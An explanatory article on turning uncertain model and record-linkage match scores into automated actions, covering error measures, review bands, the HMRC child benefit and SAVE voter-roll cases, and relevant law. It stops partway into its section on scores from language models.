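# How Uncertainty in AI Judgements Should Be Passed to the Rules That Act on Them

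## From a fuzzy judgement to a fixed rule

Organisations constantly have to decide things like whether two records describe the same person or whether a message counts as a complaint. A program cannot look up the answer, so software sends the question to a model and passes the reply to program logic that pays, blocks, merges or deletes something. A judgement is the model's answer to a fuzzy question like these. A rule is the fixed program logic or written procedure that acts on the judgement. A score is any number the model gives with its judgement, whether or not that number behaves like a probability.

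Judgements come in degrees, but most rules accept only a yes or a no. Statisticians met this problem long before language models existed, in record linkage, which means matching records that have no identifier in common. Since the 1960s they have had a fairly good way of handling it, which is to let the rule act alone on clear cases and give unclear ones to a person.

### What the if-statement throws away

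A hypothetical benefits office compares its payment list with another agency's records to find people who no longer qualify. One pair of records reads "Maria Kowalska, 12 Mill Lane" and "M. Kowalski, 21 Mill Lane", with the same date of birth. The office's model estimates the match probability, which is the probability that both records belong to the same person given the evidence, at 0.71. The programmer has written `same_person = score > 0.5` and, further down, `if same_person: stop_payment()`.

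The 0.71 is no longer available when that last line runs. If the scores are calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, about 29 of every 100 pairs scored 0.71 concern two different people, compared with about one of every 100 pairs scored 0.99. Given 100 pairs of each kind, the rule stops the payment in all 200 cases, and the database records "true" for each. A clerk handling a complaint a month later can't tell which matches were nearly certain, and nobody can raise the cut-off afterwards without running the model again.

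The programmer chose a cut-off of 0.5, probably because it is the usual default. Asking the model for only a yes or no would leave the office worse off, because the model would still have a cut-off inside it and nobody could change it.

*Sem-Detect* (2026) describes a system that sorts peer reviews of scientific papers into human-written, AI-generated and AI-refined. By default it picks the class with the highest probability, so a review with 0.51 for AI-generated and 0.48 for human-written is labelled "AI-generated". That label amounts to an accusation, and here it would rest on a near tie. The developers therefore added a confidence threshold. With the threshold at 0.80, the system still classified 79% of reviews automatically and got 94.7% of those right, and the remaining 21% went to a person. Its correct predictions had an average confidence of 0.91 and its wrong ones 0.72, so a prediction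 at 0.71 would have about the same confidence as its average mistake.

For the benefits office, the equivalent repair takes two numbers. Above an upper cut-off, say 0.95, the rule accepts the match automatically. Below a lower cut-off, say 0.20, it rejects the match automatically. The scores in between form the review band, where the rule makes no decision and a person looks at the case. Record linkage calls that person's work clerical review. The Kowalska pair, at 0.71, goes to a clerk, and the payment continues in the meantime. (The 0.95 and 0.20 are placeholders. Choosing them well takes some work.)

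### Counting the errors

A rule that accepts or rejects matches can make two kinds of error. A false match is a pair that the rule accepts although the records belong to different people. A missed match is a true match that the rule does not accept. The standard measures for these errors are precision, the share of accepted matches that are right, and recall, the share of true matches that the rule accepts.

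Suppose the office has 100,000 candidate pairs, of which 2,000 are true matches. The base rate, the share of candidates that are true matches, is 2%. The other 98,000 pairs are records about different people. If the rule has a recall of 90% and accepts 0.1% of the non-matches, it accepts 1,800 true matches (90% of 2,000) and 98 false ones (0.1% of 98,000).

| | Same person | Different people | Total |
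|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 1,800 | 98 | 1,898 |
| Not accepted | 200 | 97,902 | 98,102 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Some of the 200 missed matches may be in the review band, where a clerk can still find them. The 98 false matches are more urgent, because each can stop someone's payment merely over a similar name.

Whether 98 false matches is a lot depends on the denominator. The false match rate is the share of true non-matches that the rule accepts, which is 98 out of 98,000, or 0.1%. The false match share, which equals 1 minus precision, is the share of accepted matches that are wrong. That is 98 out of 1,898, or 5.2%. The second figure is about fifty times the first, although both count the same 98 people.

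In general, with false match rate *f*, recall *r* and base rate *b*:

false match share = *f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *r* *b*]

The high false match share comes mostly from the low base rate. If the office compares 500,000 pairs, with the same 2,000 true matches among them, a false match rate of 0.1% produces 498 false matches. The false match share rises to about 22%, even though the model is as good at telling people apart as before.

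This is why a very low false match rate is weak evidence of a good matcher. *Entity Resolution with Empirically Motivated Priors* (2014) notes that non-matches are so numerous that virtually any method will have a tiny false match rate, whatever its quality, so it measures the share of links that are wrong instead. *Quality assessment in data linkage*, by Doidge, Christen and Harron, makes a similar point about specificity, the share of non-matches that a rule correctly leaves unlinked, which is 99.9% for the office's rule. Accuracy is weak evidence too, since a rule that accepted no pairs would be right on 98% of them, compared with 99.7% for the office's rule.

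The literature does not keep the false match rate and the false match share apart. Fellegi and Sunter's *Theory for Record Linkage* (1969), which gave the field its mathematics, defines its error as the probability of linking a pair given that the pair is unmatched. This is a false match rate. Doidge and his co-authors use "rate" for 1 minus precision, which is a false match share, and concede in a note to one table that they use the word "very loosely". At the US Census Bureau, Layne, Wagner and Rothhaas (2014) divided false matches by the number of records that had received an identifier, which gives a false match share, although their paper is titled *Estimating Record Linkage False Match Rate for the Person Identification Validation System*. In one test on Medicare data, the result was 129,480 out of 49,374,794, or 0.262%. Yancey's slides, *Record Linkage*, also from the Census Bureau,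 give both measures under one definition. The wording describes the probability that a designated link is a non-match, but the formula directly underneath is the probability of a link given a non-match.

This mix-up can let through many more false matches than the office expects. Suppose the office's contract with its software supplier allows "a false match rate of 1%". If the office means that 1% of accepted matches may be wrong, it expects about 18 false matches alongside the 1,800 true ones. If the supplier takes it to mean that 1% of non-matches may be accepted, 980 false matches are within the limit, and 35% of the accepted matches are wrong. Each party could cite a source for its reading, so the contract should state the denominator.

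The term "missed match" can also mislead. Comparing every record with every other is usually impossible, so matching systems first use blocking, which keeps only pairs that agree on something simple. Winkler, in *Matching and Record Linkage*, gives the example of two lists of 300,000 businesses each, which make 90 billion possible pairs but only 30 million with the same postal code. Winkler reserves "missed matches" for true matches that blocking leaves out. The office's recall of 90% covers only the 2,000 true matches among its candidate pairs. If blocking dropped another 300, the table above does not include them.

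### Where the three-way decision comes from

The first known paper on record linkage, by Dunn, appeared in 1946. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020), a survey of the field, notes that Dunn treated it as a logistics problem, and credits Newcombe and colleagues with the first automatic computer-based solution, in 1959. Newcombe's group already used odds, which measured how much more often a pattern of agreement occurred among true matches than among non-matches.

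Fellegi and Sunter, at Canada's Dominion Bureau of Statistics, turned this into a theory ten years later. Their rule classes each pair as a link, a non-link or a possible link. The user sets how much error to tolerate in the links and in the non-links, and the best rule is the one that puts the fewest pairs in the possible-link group at those error levels. Possible links required "expensive manual linkage operations", and Fellegi and Sunter doubted the usefulness of a linkage process that produced many. Their theory also covers the single cut-off, because a user who tolerates enough error can move the two cut-offs together until the middle group is empty. The programmer's 0.5 is therefore a legitimate special case, provided that somebody has deliberately accepted the errors.

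The alternative at the time was fully manual matching, which was also imperfect. Winkler recalls in the same chapter that clerks read through alphabetical printouts and could miss a match if a name was oddly misspelled or the two records were a few pages apart. Even after long training, their decisions were sometimes inconsistent.

The best-known numbers on what computers changed come from the check on the 1990 US census. To estimate how many people the census had missed, the Census Bureau ran an independent survey of selected blocks and matched it against the census forms. Winkler (2001), in *Record Linkage Software and Methods for Merging Administrative Lists*, a Census Bureau report, gives these figures:

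| Matching | Clerks | Months | False match rate | Share of matching done by computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully clerical | 3,000 | 6 | 5% | 0% |
| 1988 | 600 | 1.5 | 0.5% | 70% |
| 1990 | 200 | 1.5 | 0.2% | 75% |

Yancey's slides carry the same table, so the numbers were at least the Bureau's settled account. However, only the 1990 row describes a full-scale operation, since Winkler scaled up the other two from samples. *Overview of Record Linkage and Current Research Directions* (Winkler, 2006) estimates that the clerical alternative would have taken 3,000 people three months, where the earlier table has six. The work therefore fell from 18,000 clerk-months to 300 according to the table, or from 9,000 to 300 using the later estimate, which is a very large saving either way.

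The table also doesn't define "false match rate". It probably means the share of accepted matches that are false. If it meant the share of non-matching pairs that clerks accept, a 5% rate would give the benefits office 4,900 false matches and at most 2,000 true ones.

Two hundred clerks remained in 1990 because a small proportion of the forms lacked both first name and age, according to Winkler's 2006 paper. A clerk had to find the missing details elsewhere or send someone to the address. The clerks were adding information that the computer did not have, rather than making a better judgement from the same two records.

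A second Census Bureau case suggests that the labour saved depended on the quality of the score as well as on having a review band. For the 1987 Census of Agriculture, staff used an improvised rule to find duplicates in a mailing list assembled from twelve sources. The rule already had three outcomes. It marked 6.6% of records as duplicates automatically and set aside 28.9% for review, which took clerks 14,000 hours. By 1992 the Bureau had software that followed Fellegi and Sunter's model and coped much better with misspellings. It kept the three outcomes but marked 12.8% automatically and set aside 19.7%, and the review took 6,500 hours. With the better score, duplicates in the finished list also fell from roughly 10% to roughly 2%.

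The scheme is still in use. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) applies two thresholds to a working record-matching system, which accepts confident matches, rejects clearly distinct pairs and sends the pairs in between to manual review. The paper also proposes the scheme for fraud detection, medical images and content moderation.

### The same decision with a less certain score

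An office that uses a language model to compare two records, or to sort complaints from other mail, faces the same decision. The model can label each pair "match" or "no match" and attach a score, as in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching* (2025), and the rule can compare that score with an upper and a lower cut-off, but it is much less clear what the score means.

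In classical record linkage the score is a match weight, which a statistician builds from estimates of how often each field agrees among matches and among non-matches, so others can inspect how it was derived. Even so, Doidge et al. warn that turning such weights into match probabilities takes stronger assumptions than ranking pairs by them. A language model's number has no such construction behind it. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, point out that nothing the model computes while writing an answer gives the probability that the whole answer is correct. They then had a model state its own confidence. With a cut-off of 0.5, the stated scores let through almost every answer, and 82% of the accepted answers were right, compared with about 80% of all answers, so the gate barely improved accuracy. They tested one small model, mostly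 on reading-comprehension questions, so a stronger model might well do better.

Other signals are available, such as the probabilities that the model assigns to the words of its answer, but these can disagree with its stated confidence. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model may be well calibrated on one of these signals and badly calibrated on the other. Studies that compare the two have reached opposite conclusions about which is better, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that the result can depend on how one measures, even when the answers are the same.

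Misreading the confidence score can make the rule do the opposite of what was intended. When a language model answers "no" with a confidence of 0.95, the 0.95 is its confidence in the "no". Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, subtract the confidence in a "no" from 1, which here gives a match probability of 0.05. If a programmer at the benefits office skips the subtraction and compares 0.95 with the upper cut-off, the rule stops payments to the people the model was most confident were not matches.

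## Deciding what a match is allowed to trigger

The benefits office has to decide what happens to people who score above its upper cut-off before it can choose the cut-off itself. A cut-off of 0.95 is needlessly strict if the rule only writes a line in a log, but it may be far too lax if the rule cancels a payment and demands the last two years' money back. The office should probably choose the mildest action that still achieves the rule's purpose.

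### Ranking the actions

When two records match, the office can do at least six things.

| Action | What a false match costs the person | How the office undoes it |
|---|---|---|
| Log the match | Nothing | Deletes the entry |
| Ask for more data, such as payroll records | Nothing they would notice | Nothing to undo |
| Notify the person | Worry and paperwork | Apologises |
| Delay one payment for a few days while a clerk looks | Perhaps a late bill | Pays it |
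| Suspend payments until the person proves entitlement | Weeks without the money | Pays the arrears, though not the cost of borrowing in the meantime |
| Terminate the claim and reclaim past payments | The income, plus a debt | Hears an appeal, if the person makes one in time |

Of 100 pairs scored 0.71, like the Kowalska pair, about 29 concern two different people. Logging all 100 or looking them up in the payroll records harms nobody. Writing to all 100 means about 29 puzzling letters, which is tolerable if the letters don't reveal somebody else's details. Suspending all 100 payments takes income from about 29 people who did nothing wrong, which few offices would want to defend. At 0.99, suspension looks more reasonable, but terminating without a letter is still hard to justify, because a letter costs little and the one person in 100 who is wrongly matched could lose the payment permanently.

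The office should set a higher cut-off for each harsher action, and how much higher depends on the harm each kind of error does. But higher cut-offs aren't enough, because the milder actions also bring in evidence that the score didn't include. A payroll record or a reply from Ms Kowalska could settle the question in a way that no cut-off on the original score can. Many matches also arrive with no score, so a cut-off can't be applied to them.

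More harmful actions are usually harder to undo, but there are exceptions. Merging two records does no immediate harm, but it can't be undone if the program overwrites the originals. Sometimes a false "no" does more harm than a false "yes". When a model sorts complaints from other mail, a false "no" can leave a real complaint unanswered, while a false "yes" gives a clerk one extra letter to read.

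### The UK child benefit case

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants generally have to live in the UK, but a family can claim for a newborn and have no further contact with HMRC until the child turns 16, so HMRC often doesn't find out when people move abroad. In 2021 it realised that the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, held travel data that might help. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, describes what followed in *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

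The Home Office matched Child Benefit records against airline data and returned the claimants who seemed to have been abroad for 12 weeks or longer. HMRC staff then opened the enquiries and suspended the payments by hand. HMRC told the auditors that it did not automate these decisions or the decision to end a claim. The case involved no AI model and no score, but it is still a good example of an uncertain judgement feeding a fixed procedure, and the auditors recorded it in unusual detail.

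Both departments knew that the match had gaps. The data came mainly from passenger details that airlines submit before departure, so a family that cancelled a holiday at the last minute could appear to have left. The match covered only flights, so people who flew out and came home by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel seemed never to have returned, as did people in Northern Ireland who flew out and came back across the land border with Ireland. The Home Office advised HMRC that the data could start an enquiry but could not settle residency on its own.

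In the pilot, HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants, and 4,262 came back as matches. Routine checks, such as whether the claimant had died, removed 79. Experienced compliance staff then looked for the remaining 4,183 in the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) system, which records wages and the tax on them, and dropped 527 people who seemed to have an ongoing job in the UK. HMRC opened enquiries into the other 3,656, immediately suspended their payments and wrote to them asking for proof of residence.

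HMRC could have notified people first and kept paying them, but it told the auditors that immediate suspension was in line with its approach to similar small-scale exercises. In the pilot, 61% of enquiries found an ineligible claimant, compared with 50% in HMRC's other Child Benefit checks. That was a good reason to open enquiries but a weak reason to suspend payments first, because the other 39% were 1,411 eligible claimants whose payments had stopped.

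**The first rollout.** Three things changed between the pilot and August 2025. HMRC moved the payroll check to the end of the process because the experienced tax credits staff it had planned to use weren't available in time, and it judged the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. HMRC also lengthened the form for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area from 14 questions to 73. And the Home Office began looking for absences over the last five years instead of the last 12 months.

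Nobody at HMRC had decided on the five years. Staff noticed the longer period only after the rollout had begun, because the proportion of claimants who matched was about the same as before. This made HMRC more likely to question a claim for a child born after the parent's absence. A workshop of operational and policy staff had agreed the changes to the payroll check and the form without a formal risk assessment. No single senior official was responsible for the exercise.

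By October HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. The auditors compared the results with the pilot's, as of April 2026:

| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Confirmed eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Removed by the payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Still open | 0 | 628 (3%) |

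In the pilot, the 527 people in the payroll row lost no money and probably never knew that anyone had looked at them. In the rollout, HMRC had already suspended payments to the 5,327 people in that row when it brought back a simplified check in late October. Together with the confirmed eligible, they make 14,156 people, or 59%, whose payments HMRC stopped but whose claims it later accepted. The summary that the National Audit Office published with its report mentions "over 8000" eligible claimants, which seems to leave out the payroll group.

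The fall from 54% to 38% doesn't measure the match alone. HMRC attributes it to letting claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, which probably lowered the standard of proof, and it thinks the simplified payroll check erred in the claimant's favour. HMRC also ended payments to people who didn't reply, which biases the figures in the other direction, because some of the "confirmed ineligible" may never have opened the letter.

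Giving notice would have cost little compared with the rollout's gross savings, which HMRC puts at £60 million. At 2026-27 rates, the benefit is £27.05 a week for a first child and £17.90 for each further one. Four more weeks of payments to all 9,010 ineligible claimants would have cost about £1 million if each had one child, or £1.6 million if each had two, and HMRC could have tried to reclaim it. The 14,156 eligible people would have kept their payments while they replied, and HMRC might have had fewer than the 22,500 calls it handled.

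The redesigned process began its second rollout in March 2026, with 50 new enquiries a week. HMRC has put the payroll check back at the start. Claimants have a month to reply before HMRC suspends anything, then another month before it makes a final decision. The data now include ferry and tunnel journeys. HMRC excludes Northern Ireland claimants who travelled to Ireland and cases where the child was born after the absence. It sends a long questionnaire only to people whose first reply suggests they need it.

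HMRC's chief executive gave the latest figures in a letter to Parliament (Marks, 2026). By 27 July, HMRC had closed about 23,700 cases from the first rollout and found 39% ineligible. In Northern Ireland it had opened 826 enquiries, and 744 of the claimants (90%) were eligible. HMRC had also opened almost 4,100 enquiries since March. Of the roughly 650 it had closed, almost half concerned ineligible claimants.

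That "almost half" is provisional. In the first rollout, the proportion rose from 8% in December to 41% in February because ineligible cases took longer to close. HMRC now treats the exercise as normal business and expects it to save less than the £350 million it estimated in 2024. To make up some of the difference, HMRC proposes to lengthen the search period again, this time deliberately and with safeguards for children born after the absence.

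### Voter rolls and the SAVE database

Officials in different US states have let the same match trigger different actions. Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE) is a federal service for checking someone's immigration or citizenship status. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), runs it. Like the child benefit match, it compares records and is not an AI model.

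According to Friedman and Orey's *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice* (2026), the government created SAVE in 1987 for agencies that grant benefits, and election offices rarely used it. In 2025 USCIS dropped the fees, connected Social Security and State Department data, and let officials search by Social Security number and upload thousands of records at once. States then began checking whole voter rolls. *Flaws in Government Tool to ID Noncitizen Voters* (2026), from a fact-checking project at the Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports that early checks flagged about 10,000 potential noncitizens among about 49 million registrations.

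The Bipartisan Policy Center, the Washington think tank where Friedman and Orey work, published the first systematic study in December 2026, a month after the midterm elections. *1 in 5 'potential noncitizens' flagged by DHS database are citizens* (Stella, 2026) reports that SAVE flagged 0.018% of the voters it checked and that 22% of those flagged were citizens. The think tank believes the true share is "likely higher". Stella's outlet, Democracy Docket, is openly hostile to the programme, but News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026) gives the same 22%.

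SAVE flags 180 of every million voters it checks, and about 40 of those 180 are citizens. It therefore wrongly flags about 0.004% of voters, and 22% of its flags are wrong. The 22% comes from the four jurisdictions with detailed data, so this is only a rough national picture. The press has already confused the share of flags that are wrong with the share of voters wrongly flagged. Nissenbaum (2026), in *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable*, writes that the system misidentified "at least one in five American voters", which would be tens of millions of people.

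The think tank concluded that SAVE is valuable as a first screen but performs poorly when used alone to decide citizenship. This supports ranking actions. Because 22% of flags are wrong, a flag justifies checking another file but gives very little reason to stop someone from voting.

Texas chose to investigate first. In October 2025, state officials sent the flagged names to the counties and told them to look into each person's citizenship, The Fulcrum reports. Travis County received 97 names. The county later said that the state's Department of Public Safety had already verified the citizenship of 65 of them, according to The Washington Times (2026), although The Fulcrum reported only 11. Either way, the state could have taken those people off the list by checking its own files before sending out any names.

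The office of Missouri's secretary of state, Denny Hoskins, told clerks to temporarily bar flagged voters from casting ballots before anyone had verified the flags. When The Texas Tribune asked whether that was a problem, Hoskins called it a "good point". A temporary bar can't be fully reversed if it overlaps with an election, because the person has lost that vote whatever the clerk later finds.

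Sending a notice has risks too, since a voter who misses the letter could still be removed from the rolls. A state that chooses a mild action may not control what else a match triggers. According to The Texas Tribune, people flagged by SAVE are also referred to DHS for possible criminal investigation, so a county that only sends a letter may be writing to someone whose name investigators already have.

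The Justice Department has sued states that refuse to hand over their voter lists, saying it wants to ensure that they comply with federal law and keep accurate rolls (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A spokeswoman for the Texas secretary of state called SAVE "the preeminent data source on citizenship". USCIS reports an accuracy rate of about 98%. According to The Washington Times, that rate applies to the manual checks its staff make after a person who claims citizenship fails the first comparison. The 98% and the think tank's 22% may both be right if most manual checks clear the person and count as accurate, while the errors are concentrated among the few people who remain flagged.

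USCIS also describes the most common errors. Some people born abroad were citizens from birth but never obtained an official record of citizenship. Others arrived as children with green cards and became citizens automatically through a parent, but the government's files still list them as green card holders. SAVE can find the right person and still give the wrong answer because the record is out of date. Even a match probability of 0.99 would not prevent this error. The child benefit match had a similar weakness, since a cancelled trip can belong to the right claimant without showing where they live.

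The label on a match can also become wrong at a later step. In July 2026 DHS said it had found about 2,500 noncitizen voters in Georgia. Groves (2026) reports in *Most ‘noncitizen voters’ DHS found in Georgia were never voters at all* that most had applied to register and were still "pending". Georgia had apparently put these people on hold, and DHS counted them as voters.

A federal court in Washington blocked the 2025 changes in June 2026, and the Supreme Court allowed them to resume on 25 September (NPR, *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks*, 2026). Five weeks before the election, News From The States' *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* (2026) found no purges large enough to affect the results.

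### What the law puts between a match and a penalty

The June ruling found violations of the Social Security Act, the Privacy Act and a law on how agencies make decisions, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *LWV v. DHS Summary Judgment Opinion*. The Privacy Act contains the closest thing American law has to a ranking of actions, which Congress added through the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, mainly for federal benefits.

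Under the 1988 act, an agency may not suspend, terminate, reduce or finally deny a benefit because of a match until it has independently verified the specific facts it wants to rely on. If a match suggests undeclared savings, for example, the agency has to establish the amount, and whether and when the person could actually use the money. The agency must also send the person its findings, explain how to contest them, and wait for the response period to end, which is 30 days unless the programme has its own period. The act makes exceptions for some data that an agency's review board considers highly reliable and for threats to public health or safety.

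HMRC isn't subject to this law, but its first rollout would have failed the notice requirement and, in most cases, the verification requirement, because the suspension came with the first letter. The March 2026 redesign comes much closer to meeting them. A US benefits office that wrote `if same_person: stop_payment()` would break the law however accurate its model was, unless an exception applied.

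Written duties don't guarantee that anyone carries them out. EPIC (2026), a privacy group and a plaintiff in the SAVE lawsuit, cites a finding by the congressional audit office that USCIS lacked sufficient controls to ensure that agencies completed the extra verification steps. The act also fits voter rolls badly, because it defines matching mostly in terms of benefits, debts and federal payrolls. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) noted that little thought had gone into the procedural protections that flagged voters should have.

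European law instead starts from whether a person was involved in the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and specific laws. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

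In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice largely stopped organisations from avoiding Article 22 by having one company produce a score and another make the decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that gives lenders an estimate of how likely a person is to repay. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A software supplier's match probability could therefore count as the decision at the benefits office, even with a clerk in between, if the clerk almost always follows it. An office that wants to argue otherwise needs records of clerks disagreeing with the score.

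The European Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 in November 2025, so an office should check which version is in force. The UK replaced its own version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which permits more automated decisions if certain safeguards are in place.

Article 22 might not have helped the child benefit claimants much anyway, because HMRC staff suspended the payments by hand. But in the first rollout those staff had no payroll evidence to check. The American duty to verify the facts seems to address this kind of failure better than a requirement for human involvement.

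### What the model should hand over

A rule can choose between a letter and a suspension only if it receives more than "true". For the Kowalska pair, the office's model and the program around it could pass on a record like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Judgement | Same person |
| Score | 0.71, as a match probability |
| Band | Review, for the action "suspend payment" |
| Evidence used | Same date of birth; surnames differ by one letter; house numbers 12 and 21; date of each source record |
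| Model version | Version of the model, its instructions and the cut-offs |

The score needs a definition, so that nobody mistakes confidence in a "no" for the probability of a match. The band needs to be listed with the action it applies to. If letters have a lower cut-off than suspensions, a score of 0.71 might allow an automatic letter but require review before a suspension. A program should work out the band from the score, so that the office can move a cut-off without running the model again.

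The evidence field might have exposed HMRC's five-year search period early. If each match had included the dates of the supposed absence, a member of staff reading an enquiry in August 2025 could have noticed that the trip was in 2021, or that the child was born after it. Evidence also helps when somebody asks for reasons. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, which a number like 0.71 wouldn't provide on its own.

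The version label has to cover the settings and the search criteria as well as the model. The travel match was nominally the same in the pilot and the rollout, and a new version label might have prompted someone to ask what had changed.

The judgement also needs a third value, "not determined", for when the model can't reach an answer because a date of birth is missing, a file is unreadable or the request times out. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, reports that before 2025 SAVE could return "unconfirmed" as well as "citizen" or "noncitizen", and a second, manual check had to follow.

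"Not determined" is different from a score of 0.5. A score of 0.5 means the model rated the evidence for and against a match as balanced, so a clerk should look at the pair. "Not determined" usually means something is missing, and a clerk who receives the same incomplete records won't be able to decide either. The first step is then to get the missing data or run the request again.

Programs often lose the third value by accident. In Python, an empty value counts as false in a condition, so `if not same_person: approve_second_claim()` would approve the claim when the model had given no answer. Database searches can also miss these cases. If one search finds scores above 0.95, another finds scores below 0.20 and a third finds everything in between, a row with no score will not appear in any of the results.

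The rule should therefore deal with "not determined" before it looks at the band:

```
if record.judgement == "not determined":
    request_missing_data(record)
elif record.band == "accept":
    send_notice(record)
elif record.band == "review":
    send_to_clerk(record)
elif record.band == "reject":
    keep_paying(record)
else:
    raise ValueError("unknown band")
```

Even in the "accept" branch, the program only sends a notice, and payment continues until the person replies or the response period ends. If someone adds a new band and forgets to update the rule, the final branch stops the program with an error so that nobody loses a payment by default.

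## Getting a usable score from the model

Almost any model will produce a number between 0 and 1, but it is harder for the benefits office to find one whose meaning it can explain. The match weight from classical record linkage has the clearest meaning, and it makes it easier to see what is missing from the numbers language models produce.

### How a match weight works

A match weight needs two probabilities for each field that both records contain. The m-probability is the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. It is below 1 because people marry, move house and mistype things. The u-probability is the chance that the field agrees by coincidence when the records belong to different people. Resnick's *The Estimation of Match Validity under the Fellegi-Sunter Paradigm* gives the example of month of birth, which two strangers share about one time in 12, while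 two records for the same person should agree on it more than 90% of the time.

Dividing m by u gives the likelihood ratio, or how much likelier the agreement is among matches than among non-matches. The match weight is the base-2 logarithm of that ratio, so each extra point doubles it. When the field differs, the ratio becomes (1 − m)/(1 − u), which is normally below 1, and the weight is negative. With plausible values for the office, the weights look like this:

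| Field | m | u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First name | 0.90 | 0.02 | +5.5 | −3.3 |
| Surname | 0.90 | 0.005 | +7.5 | −3.3 |
| Month of birth | 0.90 | 0.083 | +3.4 | −3.2 |
| Sex | 0.98 | 0.50 | +1.0 | −4.6 |

The office adds the field weights to get the weight of the pair, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the ratios behind them. Two records with the same surname, month of birth and sex but different first names have a weight of 7.5 + 3.4 + 1.0 − 3.3 = 8.6.

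That isn't yet a match probability, because it leaves out how rare matches are. The base rate *b* supplies this:

log₂(odds of a match) = match weight + log₂(*b* / (1 − *b*))

At the office's base rate of 2%, the odds before anyone looks at a field are 1 to 49, and their base-2 logarithm is −5.6. A match probability of 0.98 means odds of 49 to 1, with a logarithm of +5.6, so a pair needs a match weight of about 11.2 to reach it. A match probability of 0.10 means odds of 1 to 9, which takes a weight of about 2.4. The pair with a weight of 8.6 has odds of about 8 to 1 and a match probability of 0.89, so it goes to a clerk.

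The same weight gives a lower match probability when matches are rarer. If the office compares 500,000 pairs containing the same 2,000 matches, a weight of 11.2 gives a match probability of only 0.91.

Software also differs on whether the weight includes the base rate. Splink, free record-linkage software from the UK's Ministry of Justice, includes it, as Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model* explains, so a Splink weight of 5.6 would mean a match probability of 0.98 for this office. A programmer who applied a cut-off of 5.6 to weights that leave out the base rate would accept pairs with a match probability as low as 0.5.

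### Estimating the weights without labels

The office can't calculate m and u directly because it doesn't know which pairs are matches. Winkler's *Machine Learning and Record Linkage* describes Fellegi and Sunter's solution. Suppose the office compares three fields, each of which either agrees or differs. There are eight possible patterns, and the office can count how many of its pairs show each one. The eight shares add up to 1, so they give seven independent equations. The seven unknowns are three m-probabilities, three u-probabilities and the base rate. The office can solve for all of them if the fields are independent of each other among matches and among non-matches.

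With more fields, the usual tool is the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. It starts from guessed values of m, u and the base rate, and uses them to calculate the probability of a match for each pattern. It then recalculates the three values as if those probabilities were counts of real matches, and repeats the two steps until the values settle.

EM sorts the pairs into two groups, which are not guaranteed to be the matches and the non-matches. Winkler advises running it on a subset that contains most of the matches and choosing the starting values from experience with similar files.

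The estimates also need to be local. For the 1990 census, the Census Bureau estimated separate values for 457 regions, because typing errors differed even between neighbouring areas. One week, clerical review rose sharply in three regions because two typists had bypassed the checks on year of birth, so nobody could compare their records on age. The weights adjusted to the worse data, and more pairs became unclear.

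Daggy, Xu and colleagues estimated m and u in *A practical approach for incorporating dependence among fields in probabilistic record linkage* (2013) while looking for duplicates among 779,466 patient records at an Indiana county health department. They compared only records with the same first and last name. They estimated that social security numbers agreed in 2.5% of the true matches. Most records probably had no number, and the team counted a missing value as a disagreement. When the numbers did agree, the weight was about 12, because they almost never agreed by chance. Sex agreed in 71% of matches and 66% of non-matches, so agreement had a weight of only about 0.1.

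### When fields agree together

Adding the weights assumes that, among non-matches, agreement on one field doesn't make agreement on another more likely. This assumption fails for names. As Resnick points out, the distribution of names varies by ethnicity, so two strangers with the same first name are more likely than usual to have the same surname.

In the office's table, agreement on both names has a weight of 13.0, which gives a match probability of 0.994. That weight is calculated as if the two agreements were unrelated, which implies that about 10 of the 98,000 non-matches agree on both names. If instead 8% of the strangers who share a first name also share a surname, about 157 non-matches agree on both, the correct weight is 9.0, and the match probability is 0.91. The inflated probability is above the placeholder cut-off of 0.95 and would stop a payment automatically, whereas the correct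 one would send the pair to a clerk.

Daggy and colleagues saw something similar with telephone numbers and zip codes, since records that match on one tend to match on the other. Their model classified 1,152 pairs as duplicates when they ignored this connection and 1,082 when they allowed for it. They thought the larger number probably included false merges, but they didn't check the records by hand, so nobody knows how many of the extra 70 were wrong.

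Splink's *Fast probabilistic data linkage at scale* warns users about the relationship between city and postcode, and between gender and first name. An office can drop one field from a related pair, combine the two into one field with four outcomes, or estimate a correction for the pair.

According to *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution*, the independence assumptions usually fail in practice. But the damage isn't always serious. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) found that Fellegi-Sunter probabilities were well calibrated on voter records from North Carolina.

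### Scores from a language model

A language model has no m or u, so the office has to derive a score from the answer or from the way the model produced it.

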